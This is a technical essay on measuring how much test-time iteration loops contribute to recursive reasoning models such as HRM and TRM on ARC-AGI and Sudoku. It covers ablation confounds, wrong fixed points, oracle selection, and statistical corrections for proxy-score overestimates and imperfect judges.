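*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports putting an ordinary Transformer of the same size into HRM's outer loop. The Transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives the scores as 35.7 per cent for the Transformer and 39.0 per cent for HRM. Most of the gain over direct prediction therefore seems to come from the outer loop, although the 21.0 per cent for direct prediction is from a different team's run. HRM also uses more computation than the Transformer, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

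ARC Prize then varied the number of passes. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. In these runs, the models with more passes at test time had also trained with more passes. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 passes and tested it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. With one pass at test time, it scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one pass.

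Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that deep supervision raised the score from 19 to 39 per cent. Together, the figures give this approximate picture:

| | One pass at test time | 16 passes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass in training | 19% | No figure |
| Up to 16 passes in training | More than 34% | 39% |

The score is 20 points higher with the loop (39 versus 19), but at least 15 of those points remain when the trained model runs only once, so running the loop at test time adds roughly 5 points or less. ARC Prize concluded that refinement matters more in training than at test time.

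The 20 points can't be divided neatly between the two effects, because the effects depend on each other. A network that never trained on its own intermediate states would probably gain little from a second pass. If the missing figure were also 19 per cent, running the loop at test time would add nothing to a network trained without it and up to 5 points to one trained with it.

Even the "single pass" in these experiments involves some iteration. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains that HRM updates its modules six times in one pass. Removing the outer loop does not remove those updates.

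On this benchmark, some of HRM's computation on the test tasks happens during training. HRM learns from the worked examples that come with the evaluation tasks, though it never sees the answers it has to produce. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, without the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the original report. An evaluator measuring how much computation on a new task contributes would have to count this training as well.

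### Two confounds

A loop can look essential because training left the first answer weak. If training scores only the final answer, the network isn't trained to make its first state decodable. The early steps can store partial results that only the later steps turn into an answer. Stopping after one step then decodes an unfinished calculation, and the result may be much worse than the answer from a network trained to respond in one pass.

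*Look, Reason, Draw a Region* (2026) contains a result that could have this cause. It describes a recursive model for predicting spatial context, trained with repeated updates to a reasoning state, repeated updates to an answer state, and repeated cycles of both. The researchers reduced these numbers after training:

| Recursion at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in training | 29.51% |
| One update to the answer state per cycle | 30.33% |
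| One cycle | 28.69% |
| One answer update and one cycle | 22.13% |
| One update to the reasoning state | 14.75% |
| No recursion | 9.02% |

Removing all recursion lowers the score by 20 points, but two of the three kinds can be removed individually with almost no loss. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 122, so the top three rows probably differ by only one case each. The trained model clearly needs some recursion, but to find out whether the task does, the researchers would have to train a comparable model to answer without it. If that model reached 25 per cent, the advantage of recursion would be under 5 points.

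Training can also bias the comparison against the loop. In Johansson's logic experiment, the decoder had trained only on states from the single pass, which gave direct decoding an advantage over the loop.

The second confound is that training with a loop can improve the network itself. Removing the loop at test time then lowers the score only slightly, even though the network would have been much worse if trained without it. The ARC Prize results show this pattern. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler successor to HRM, which uses one small network to update both a reasoning state and a current answer. On 400 tasks, a public copy of TRM scored 38.25 per cent after its first recursion step and 40.50 per cent after its fourth, with no change after two more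 steps.

The 2.25-point gain is about nine tasks. The later steps may have corrected nine answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 21. Counting both kinds of change would show whether a better stopping rule could help. Roye-Azar and colleagues measure recursion in latent cycles, the model's innermost updates, which normally run inside a longer outer loop. Their first step may therefore include more iteration than a true single pass.

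They also use "single-pass" to mean giving the model only one version of each puzzle. With one version, it scored 29.25 per cent, and with a vote over 1,000 altered versions, it scored 40.00 per cent. Both figures include recursion, so 29.25 per cent is not the accuracy without the loop, and the 10.75-point difference measures the benefit of the altered versions and the vote.

Small changes in training can affect accuracy more than the test-time loop does. Jolicoeur-Martineau raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent, without changing the recursion depth, by calculating the training gradient through a full round of recursion instead of only its last step. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) compared two ways of training equally long runs on the same benchmark. Accuracy was 47.1 per cent when they updated the weights once at the end of each run,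 and 74.7 per cent when they updated them after every segment. The second method makes more updates per run, which may explain part of the improvement.

Under deep supervision, a model trained with 16 passes can receive 16 weight updates from an example, while a single-pass model trained without the loop receives one. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of updates or train each until it stops improving.

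To address both confounds, an evaluator should train one model with the loop and one without it, then test each model with and without the loop. Chen and colleagues' Sudoku ablations compare retrained versions of their solver, so they show what each component adds to the whole approach, not what it adds at test time alone.

### Larger single-pass models

A loop does more computation than one pass through the same network, so its advantage might come from the extra computation alone. Huang, Geng and Kolter tested this on Sudoku-Extreme with networks that each apply 42 layer blocks per answer. Some of the networks reuse the same blocks several times:

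| Different blocks | Times each is applied | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 21 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 21 | 32.6% |

With equal computation, the most heavily iterated network is far more accurate than the single-pass network, and it has 5 million parameters rather than 106 million. All four networks were over 93 per cent accurate on their training puzzles, so the single-pass network had learned those puzzles without learning to solve new ones. Having fewer parameters may have limited overfitting in the iterated network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that overfitting explains why recursion beats larger networks, but has no theory to support this.

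Results with more data fit that explanation. Wang and colleagues' direct-prediction Transformer solved none of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, and 16.9 per cent after training on 3.8 million. HRM was close to perfect with the larger set, so overfitting on a small dataset probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The effect of iteration is hard to separate from that of parameter count, because a single-pass network with the same layers and computation must have more parameters.

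Huang, Geng and Kolter's abstract contrasts 2.6 per cent for single-pass models with over 99 per cent for their final system. Their results show where the 97.2-point difference arises:

| Change | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing two blocks, with equal compute | 32.6% | 30.0 |
| 16 times the depth, with better training methods | 84.8% | 52.2 |
| Random starting states and added noise in training | 86.4% | 1.6 |
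| Four times as many iterations at test time | 93.0% | 6.6 |
| 128 starting states at test time | 99.8% | 6.8 |

Only the last two steps keep the trained model fixed and change just how it is used. Together they add 13.4 points. The largest step combines greater depth with changes to training, so its gain cannot be credited to either alone.

An equal-compute comparison should count the iterations a loop uses, not the maximum it is allowed. On a version of the benchmark called Sudoku-Lite, Huang, Geng and Kolter's solver got 90.9 per cent of puzzles right with 64 iterations each. With early stopping and a limit of 256, it got 93.7 per cent right and used 23.8 iterations on average. Counting all 256 would overstate the loop's average computation more than tenfold.

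### Wrong fixed points

Average error can give a misleading idea of what each pass does. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's answers on Sudoku-Extreme after each pass. On individual puzzles, the error usually stays almost level for many passes and then drops suddenly to zero, or never drops. Averaged over all puzzles, the error falls smoothly, mostly because the sudden drop has happened on more and more puzzles.

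In some failures the state wanders or oscillates, and in others it settles at a wrong fixed point, where the board is wrong but further updates don't change the state. When Ren and Liu started HRM near such a point, it moved there and stayed for many passes, or permanently. It reached the solution in one or two passes when they started it near the correct fixed point.

More passes can also ruin a correct answer. On very easy puzzles, such as those with only one row missing, HRM kept a correct solution only about 75 per cent of the time. When it lost the solution, the loop made the result worse, and exploitation cannot be the cause because no score guides the updates. Ren and Liu attribute the failures to a lack of nearly finished puzzles in training. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard test set from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

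They also looked for a hidden objective by counting the surplus copies of digits in each row, column and box. On a full board, this equals the number of missing digits. In the example they plotted, the wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count, so small changes to the state made the board worse before it could improve. They caution that it is premature to say HRM minimizes the count. Even if it did, the count is an exact measure of rule violations, so getting stuck at a local minimum would be a failure of search rather than exploitation.

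Restarting HRM can raise accuracy even when extra passes do not. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits of each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions, ran HRM on them and took a majority vote among the runs that stopped by themselves. This raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Adding the easier training puzzles and ten saved versions of the network raised it to 96.9 per cent. An evaluator who tested only extra passes would have missed most of the gain available from extra computation, although the 96.9 per cent result also uses several sets of weights.

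### Generating a right answer and selecting it

When a system produces several candidates, it can fail because none is right or because it returns the wrong one. Oracle selection separates these failures. Its accuracy is the share of questions with at least one right candidate, which measures generation. The difference between oracle selection and the system's own selection is the scorer's loss:

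gain over a random pick = (oracle − random pick) − (oracle − actual selection)

On the pencil puzzles that Zhao and Tang tested, perfect selection among candidates would have gained 19.6 points over using a single candidate. Selecting by the model's learned stopping score achieved all but 4.6 points of that gain, but it beat a majority vote, which needs no scorer, by only 4.3 points.

Recursive solvers often use a score to choose among candidates, even though their updates don't minimize one. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) uses a learned stopping signal to choose the best candidate. Huang, Geng and Kolter choose the run whose state is changing least at the end. Exploitation is possible at this step because a run can settle firmly on a wrong board. With the original TRM training, choosing the most settled run could do worse than a majority vote. After training with random starting states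 and noise, choosing the most settled run did as well as or better than the vote for the same number of runs.

Their analysis explains what a settled state can establish. Suppose that each update near a fixed point shrinks distances by at least a factor L, which is less than 1. Then

distance to the fixed point ≤ size of the next update / (1 − L)

With L = 0.9 and an update of size 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point. It will decode correctly if the fixed point gives the right board and has a large enough margin. The size of the update provides no evidence about either condition.

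Oracle selection overstates how well a solver generates answers when the right answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99 per cent of the time. A solver that guesses at random would therefore appear to generate answers almost perfectly, and the comparison would attribute nearly every mistake to the scorer. Applying oracle selection to random guesses as a control shows how much of the oracle's accuracy comes from luck, which is a negligible amount on Sudoku.

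The difference between oracle and actual selection captures all of the scorer's loss only if the scorer did not influence which candidates were generated, as in best-of-n. In beam search, Yu and colleagues found that a verifier can discard every partial solution that would have led to the right answer, leaving no correct candidate for the oracle to select. The same happens when an energy steers every run away from the solution. The scorer's error then looks like a failure of generation. To detect it, an evaluator can compare the oracle's accuracy with that of unguided sampling at equal compute or, where an exact scorer exists, with that of a search guided by the exact scorer.

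## Correcting the loop's measured contribution for exploitation

After choosing a single-pass baseline, an evaluator needs two sets of labels to work out what the loop adds. A label is the value of the reference measure for one answer. The evaluator labels single-pass answers to learn how the proxy score relates to quality before any search, and labels the loop's answers to learn how good they are.

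### The calculation

1. Collect single-pass answers to a random sample of questions, and record each answer's proxy score S and quality V.
2. Fit a curve f(S) that gives the average quality at each score.
3. Run the loop and average f(S) over its answers. Subtracting the single pass's average quality gives the predicted improvement.
4. Measure V on a random sample of the loop's answers (the audit). Subtracting the same baseline gives the actual improvement.
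5. Subtract the actual improvement from the predicted one.

The single pass's average appears in both improvements and cancels out:

exploitation gap = average f(S) after the loop − average V after the loop

An error in the baseline therefore distorts the real gain but not the gap.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses nearly the same procedure to compare language models. It fits f by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. This is risky when a scorer overrates its top answers, because the true curve then falls at the highest scores. The paper's other version first fits a flexible curve that can fall and can also account for answer length.

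They tested the method on 4,961 chatbot prompts, with a cheap model's scores as the proxy and GPT-5's as the reference. A curve fitted on one system's answers showed no significant average error on three other systems. On a fourth, set up to give confusing, low-quality answers, it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that an audit can catch a large error, but it doesn't show how large the errors become under search, because none of these systems had searched for high scores.

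### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the single pass gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the curve predicts 85 per cent for the loop's answers. In an audit of 200 of those answers, 140 are right, or 70 per cent. The predicted gain is 25 points and the real gain is 10, so the exploitation gap is 15. Relying on the proxy score would overstate the loop's contribution by a factor of two and a half.

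The audit's standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loop's accuracy is about 64 to 76 per cent. If the other two figures are exact, the real gain is between 4 and 16 points and the gap is between 9 and 21. The audit therefore shows that the loop helps and that the proxy exaggerates the benefit, but not precisely by how much in either case.

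The other two figures will also have errors. If the 60 per cent comes from 200 different questions, the standard error of the real gain rises to 4.7 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 19. The 85 per cent depends on a curve fitted to a limited number of labels. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's settings, with 1,000 answers of which 5 per cent had labels, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90 per cent of the variance. Nominal 95 per cent intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only 15 to 52 per cent of the time. Refitting the curve on resampled data and correcting for bias raised this to between 93 and 99 per cent.

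Landesberg and Narayan suggest auditing 50 to 200 answers per system. If accuracy is about 70 per cent, auditing 50 answers would detect a 5-point gap only about one time in eight, and auditing 200 would detect it about one time in three. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,100 labels.

### The frying-pan task

In one of Khattar and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot had to put a frying pan in its place while the scorer's predictions of object positions contained random noise. The noisy and exact scorers use the same scoring rule, so their scores are on the same scale and can be subtracted without fitting a curve.

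| Candidates per decision | Damaged score | Exact score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1189 | 0.00356 | 0.115 |
| 75 | 0.1957 | −0.00135 | 0.197 |
| Change | +0.0768 | −0.0049 | +0.082 |

The damaged score predicted an improvement of 0.0768, but the exact score fell by 0.0049, a gap of 0.082. This gap exceeds the whole rise in the damaged score, so none of that rise reflected better actions.

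The scorer already overrated the selected actions by 0.115 with five candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends subtracting the baseline overestimate from the later one to separate the initial error from the error added by further optimization. The baseline here is a search with five candidates, so the 0.082 covers only the expansion from 5 to 75 candidates, not the loop's whole contribution over a single pass.

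The small fall in the exact score is uncertain, because each setting had only ten episodes and the robot may have met different situations. But the exact score clearly did not rise by anything close to 0.0768. Safe completion fell from one episode in ten to none, while the same search with the exact scorer reached ten in ten, so better actions were available.

### What goes into the gap

A gap can arise even if the search only selects lucky noise. Khattar and colleagues report a typical spread of 0.110 in the noisy scores at a single decision, across all their tasks. If scores were normally distributed with that spread, going from 5 to 75 candidates would raise the highest score by about 0.14 on average, even if the actions were no better. Selected noise could therefore account for all of the observed rise of 0.077. A curve fitted on unselected actions would probably have been almost flat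 and predicted little improvement.

Fitting a curve removes selected noise from the gap, but two other causes remain. The curve may be wrong at high scores, where the single pass supplied few labels. Isotonic regression, for instance, gives every score above the fitted range the same prediction as the highest score within it. The search may also have found answers that are worse than ordinary answers with the same score.

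The evaluator can separate these two causes by drawing many more single-pass answers, keeping those that score as high as the loop's, and labelling them. The next table adds this measurement to the invented example, in which the scorer is a verifier whose probabilities average 60 per cent on single-pass answers and 92 per cent on the loop's, an apparent gain of 32 points.

| Measurement | Accuracy | Drop from the row above | Cause of the drop |
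|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's average probability for the loop's answers | 92% | | |
| Fitted curve's prediction for the loop's answers | 85% | 7 | Selected noise |
| Ordinary answers with equally high scores | 78% | 7 | Poor fit at high scores |
| The loop's answers | 70% | 8 | Search reaching the scorer's errors |
| Single pass | 60% | 10 | None: this is the real gain |

The evaluator should match each answer only with other answers to the same question. In the earlier resampling example, pooling labels across easy and hard questions made the predicted gain 28 points too high. That difference would look like the effect of a search that finds errors, although every returned answer was an ordinary sample.

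For best-of-n, the fourth row should be zero after matching within questions. Best-of-n selects on scores alone, so winners have the same average quality as ordinary answers to the same question with the same score. This is why Gui and colleagues can calculate best-of-n quality from a labelled pool.

With enough labels, the gap for best-of-n is zero even if the scorer has many traps, because the fitted curve bends down where the traps are. A gap of zero means only that the forecast was correct, and the forecast may have been for a loss, so the evaluator should always report the real gain beside the gap.

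Gradient descent can push scores beyond the range of ordinary answers. At the end of such a run, the evaluator can't separate the scorer's poor fit at those scores from the effect of the search itself. The evaluator can, however, stop some runs while their scores are still in the ordinary range and compare the answers with ordinary ones that have the same scores. If the answers from the stopped runs are already worse, the descent is moving towards answers that the scorer overrates.

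Real improvement can push the gap in the opposite direction. In the original resampling example, 30 per cent of single-pass answers are right. The share is 79.4 per cent among answers the verifier accepts and 4.5 per cent among those it rejects. If a loop repairs answers until 60 per cent are right, and the verifier's error rates stay the same, the curve predicts only 48 per cent. The gap is −12 points because the curve still assumes the old mix of right and wrong answers. Landesberg and Narayan saw this bias when they changed the mix in their labelled data. With 30 per cent positive labels in the fitting data and about 51 per cent in the test data, their estimates were 0.14 too low. Because exploitation can offset this underestimate, a gap near zero does not rule it out.

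### Repaired and damaged answers

Very different loops can produce the same real gain of 10 points. Suppose the audit covers the same 200 questions for both systems, and the single pass gets 120 right.

| Loop | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right afterwards | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 140 | 2.1 points |
| B | 40 | 20 | 140 | 3.8 points |

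Loop A is safe to run on every question. Loop B makes one in six of the initially right answers wrong, and a developer who could tell when to keep the first answer would reach 80 per cent accuracy instead of 70. The standard errors also differ, because a gain from many changes in both directions is harder to distinguish from chance. If the system samples its answers at random, some would change even without a loop, and running the single pass twice shows how many.

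Averages over tasks can hide damage in the same way. Gui and colleagues studied 65 pairs of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers to each question. In six pairs, all involving the same programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than the average answer. Capping n where the labels showed a problem raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs, but by 9.2 points on those six. With the Starling-7B reward model, best-of-32 was 16.5 points less accurate on the programming tasks than a single answer.

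Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the curve's errors within ten bands of scores, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. With 200 audited answers, each band has about 20 answers and a standard error of around 10 points, so the check can reveal only large errors.

### Choosing the stopping point on separate questions

A developer who tries several stopping points and reports the best result will overstate the gain, because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten stopping points all give a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the developer measures each on a separate set of 200 answers. On average, the best of the ten will appear to reach 75 per cent. Using the same questions for every stopping point makes the errors more alike, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

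The remedy is to choose the stopping point on some questions and measure the gain on others, as Gui and colleagues do. They use half of each task's questions to check whether the top-scoring answers are worse than average and, if so, to choose which n to use as the cap. They measure the cap's gain on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat. This gave 130 tests for the 65 pairs. In nine of them, the cap produced a gain distinguishable from zero, and eight of those nine were on the programming benchmark.

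The split has to be by question. If answers to one question appear in both halves, a stopping point that happens to suit that question will look good in both.

A full evaluation therefore uses labels to fit the curve, choose the stopping point and measure the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that even aggregate results from a protected set leak information if they repeatedly influence when to stop. A developer who adjusts the loop after seeing the audit results needs a new audit on questions not used before.

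### Combining a small audit with many proxy scores

Proxy scores are cheap, so an evaluator may have scores for 10,000 of the loop's answers and labels for only 200. The *difference estimator* uses both:

average quality ≈ average f(S) over all the loop's answers + average of V − f(S) over the audited ones

In the invented example, the curve predicts that 85 per cent of all the answers are right. Suppose the 200 audited answers happen to score slightly higher than the rest, so the curve predicts 87 per cent for them, but only 70 per cent are right. The correction is then −17 points, which lowers the estimate for all the answers to 68 per cent. The audit alone would have given 70 per cent, 2 points higher, because it doesn't adjust for the audited answers' higher scores.

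*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this calculation the "difference estimate". It is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few labels with many predictions. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the first term has low variance because it averages so many predictions, while the second removes their bias, even if the predictor is wrong. Without the second term, intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value in every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports. Landesberg and Narayan likewise found that 95 per cent intervals from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

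*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies f(S) by a weight λ in both terms. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain audit, and λ = 1 gives the difference estimator. A well-chosen λ keeps the variance at or below the plain audit's.

The scores help more when f(S) correlates more strongly with quality among the loop's own answers. With the best λ and a very large number of scored answers, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, the 200 labels give the precision of about 556, and the standard error falls from 3.2 to 1.9 points. At 0.5, they give the precision of 267. A hard search tends to leave only high-scoring answers, and the remaining differences in score among them may have little relation to quality. At the correlation of 0.07 that Bakshi and Bose found on their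 drawer task, 10,000 proxy scores would add about as much precision as one extra label.

The method also depends on how the evaluator collects the labels. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and that the predictor is independent of the labelled data. The audit must therefore be a random sample of the loop's answers. Labels on single-pass answers can't replace this sample, because the evaluator is trying to measure what the loop changes. If the evaluator also uses the audit labels to fit the curve, each audited answer needs a prediction from a curve fitted without it. Landesberg and Narayan do this by leaving out one group of prompts at a time.

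The correction applies only to the average at the stopping point the evaluator audited. An evaluator who measures a gap of 15 points at n = 100 still doesn't know the gap at n = 1,000. When an audit fails, Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the curve on the new system's answers, or to report no estimate of its quality, rather than subtract the average error.

### When the reference measure makes mistakes

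The calculation so far treats V as the truth, but V may come from a language-model judge or a human rater. Suppose the reference measure accepts 90 per cent of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80 per cent of wrong ones (its specificity). The accuracy it reports is

reported accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

A true accuracy of 60 per cent appears as 62, and 70 per cent appears as 69, so the loop's gain of 10 points shrinks to 7. The curve's 85 per cent would appear as 79.5, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. Both differences are multiplied by 0.7, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J.

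Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the distortion with a formula from 1978:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / J

The correction makes the estimate of the loop's accuracy less precise. If the evaluator estimates the two error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers labeled by people, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.8 points, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula.

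The formula still works when the share of right answers changes, as long as the reference's error rates stay the same. A search can change those rates, because the reference may also accept wrong answers that the proxy scores highly. Suppose the loop lowers true accuracy from 60 to 57 per cent, and the reference rejects 80 per cent of the single pass's wrong answers but only 70 per cent of the loop's. Measured accuracy is then 62 per cent for the single pass and 64.2 per cent for the loop, an apparent gain of 2.2 points. Correcting both figures with the single pass's error rates raises the apparent gain to 3.1 points, although the true change is a loss of 3 points.

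Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two language models on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The bias from mismatched error rates is divided by J, so a weak judge makes it much larger. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before trusting a corrected comparison. For a loop, this means having people check samples of both the single pass's answers and the loop's, and using separate error rates if the judge's error rates differ between the two samples.
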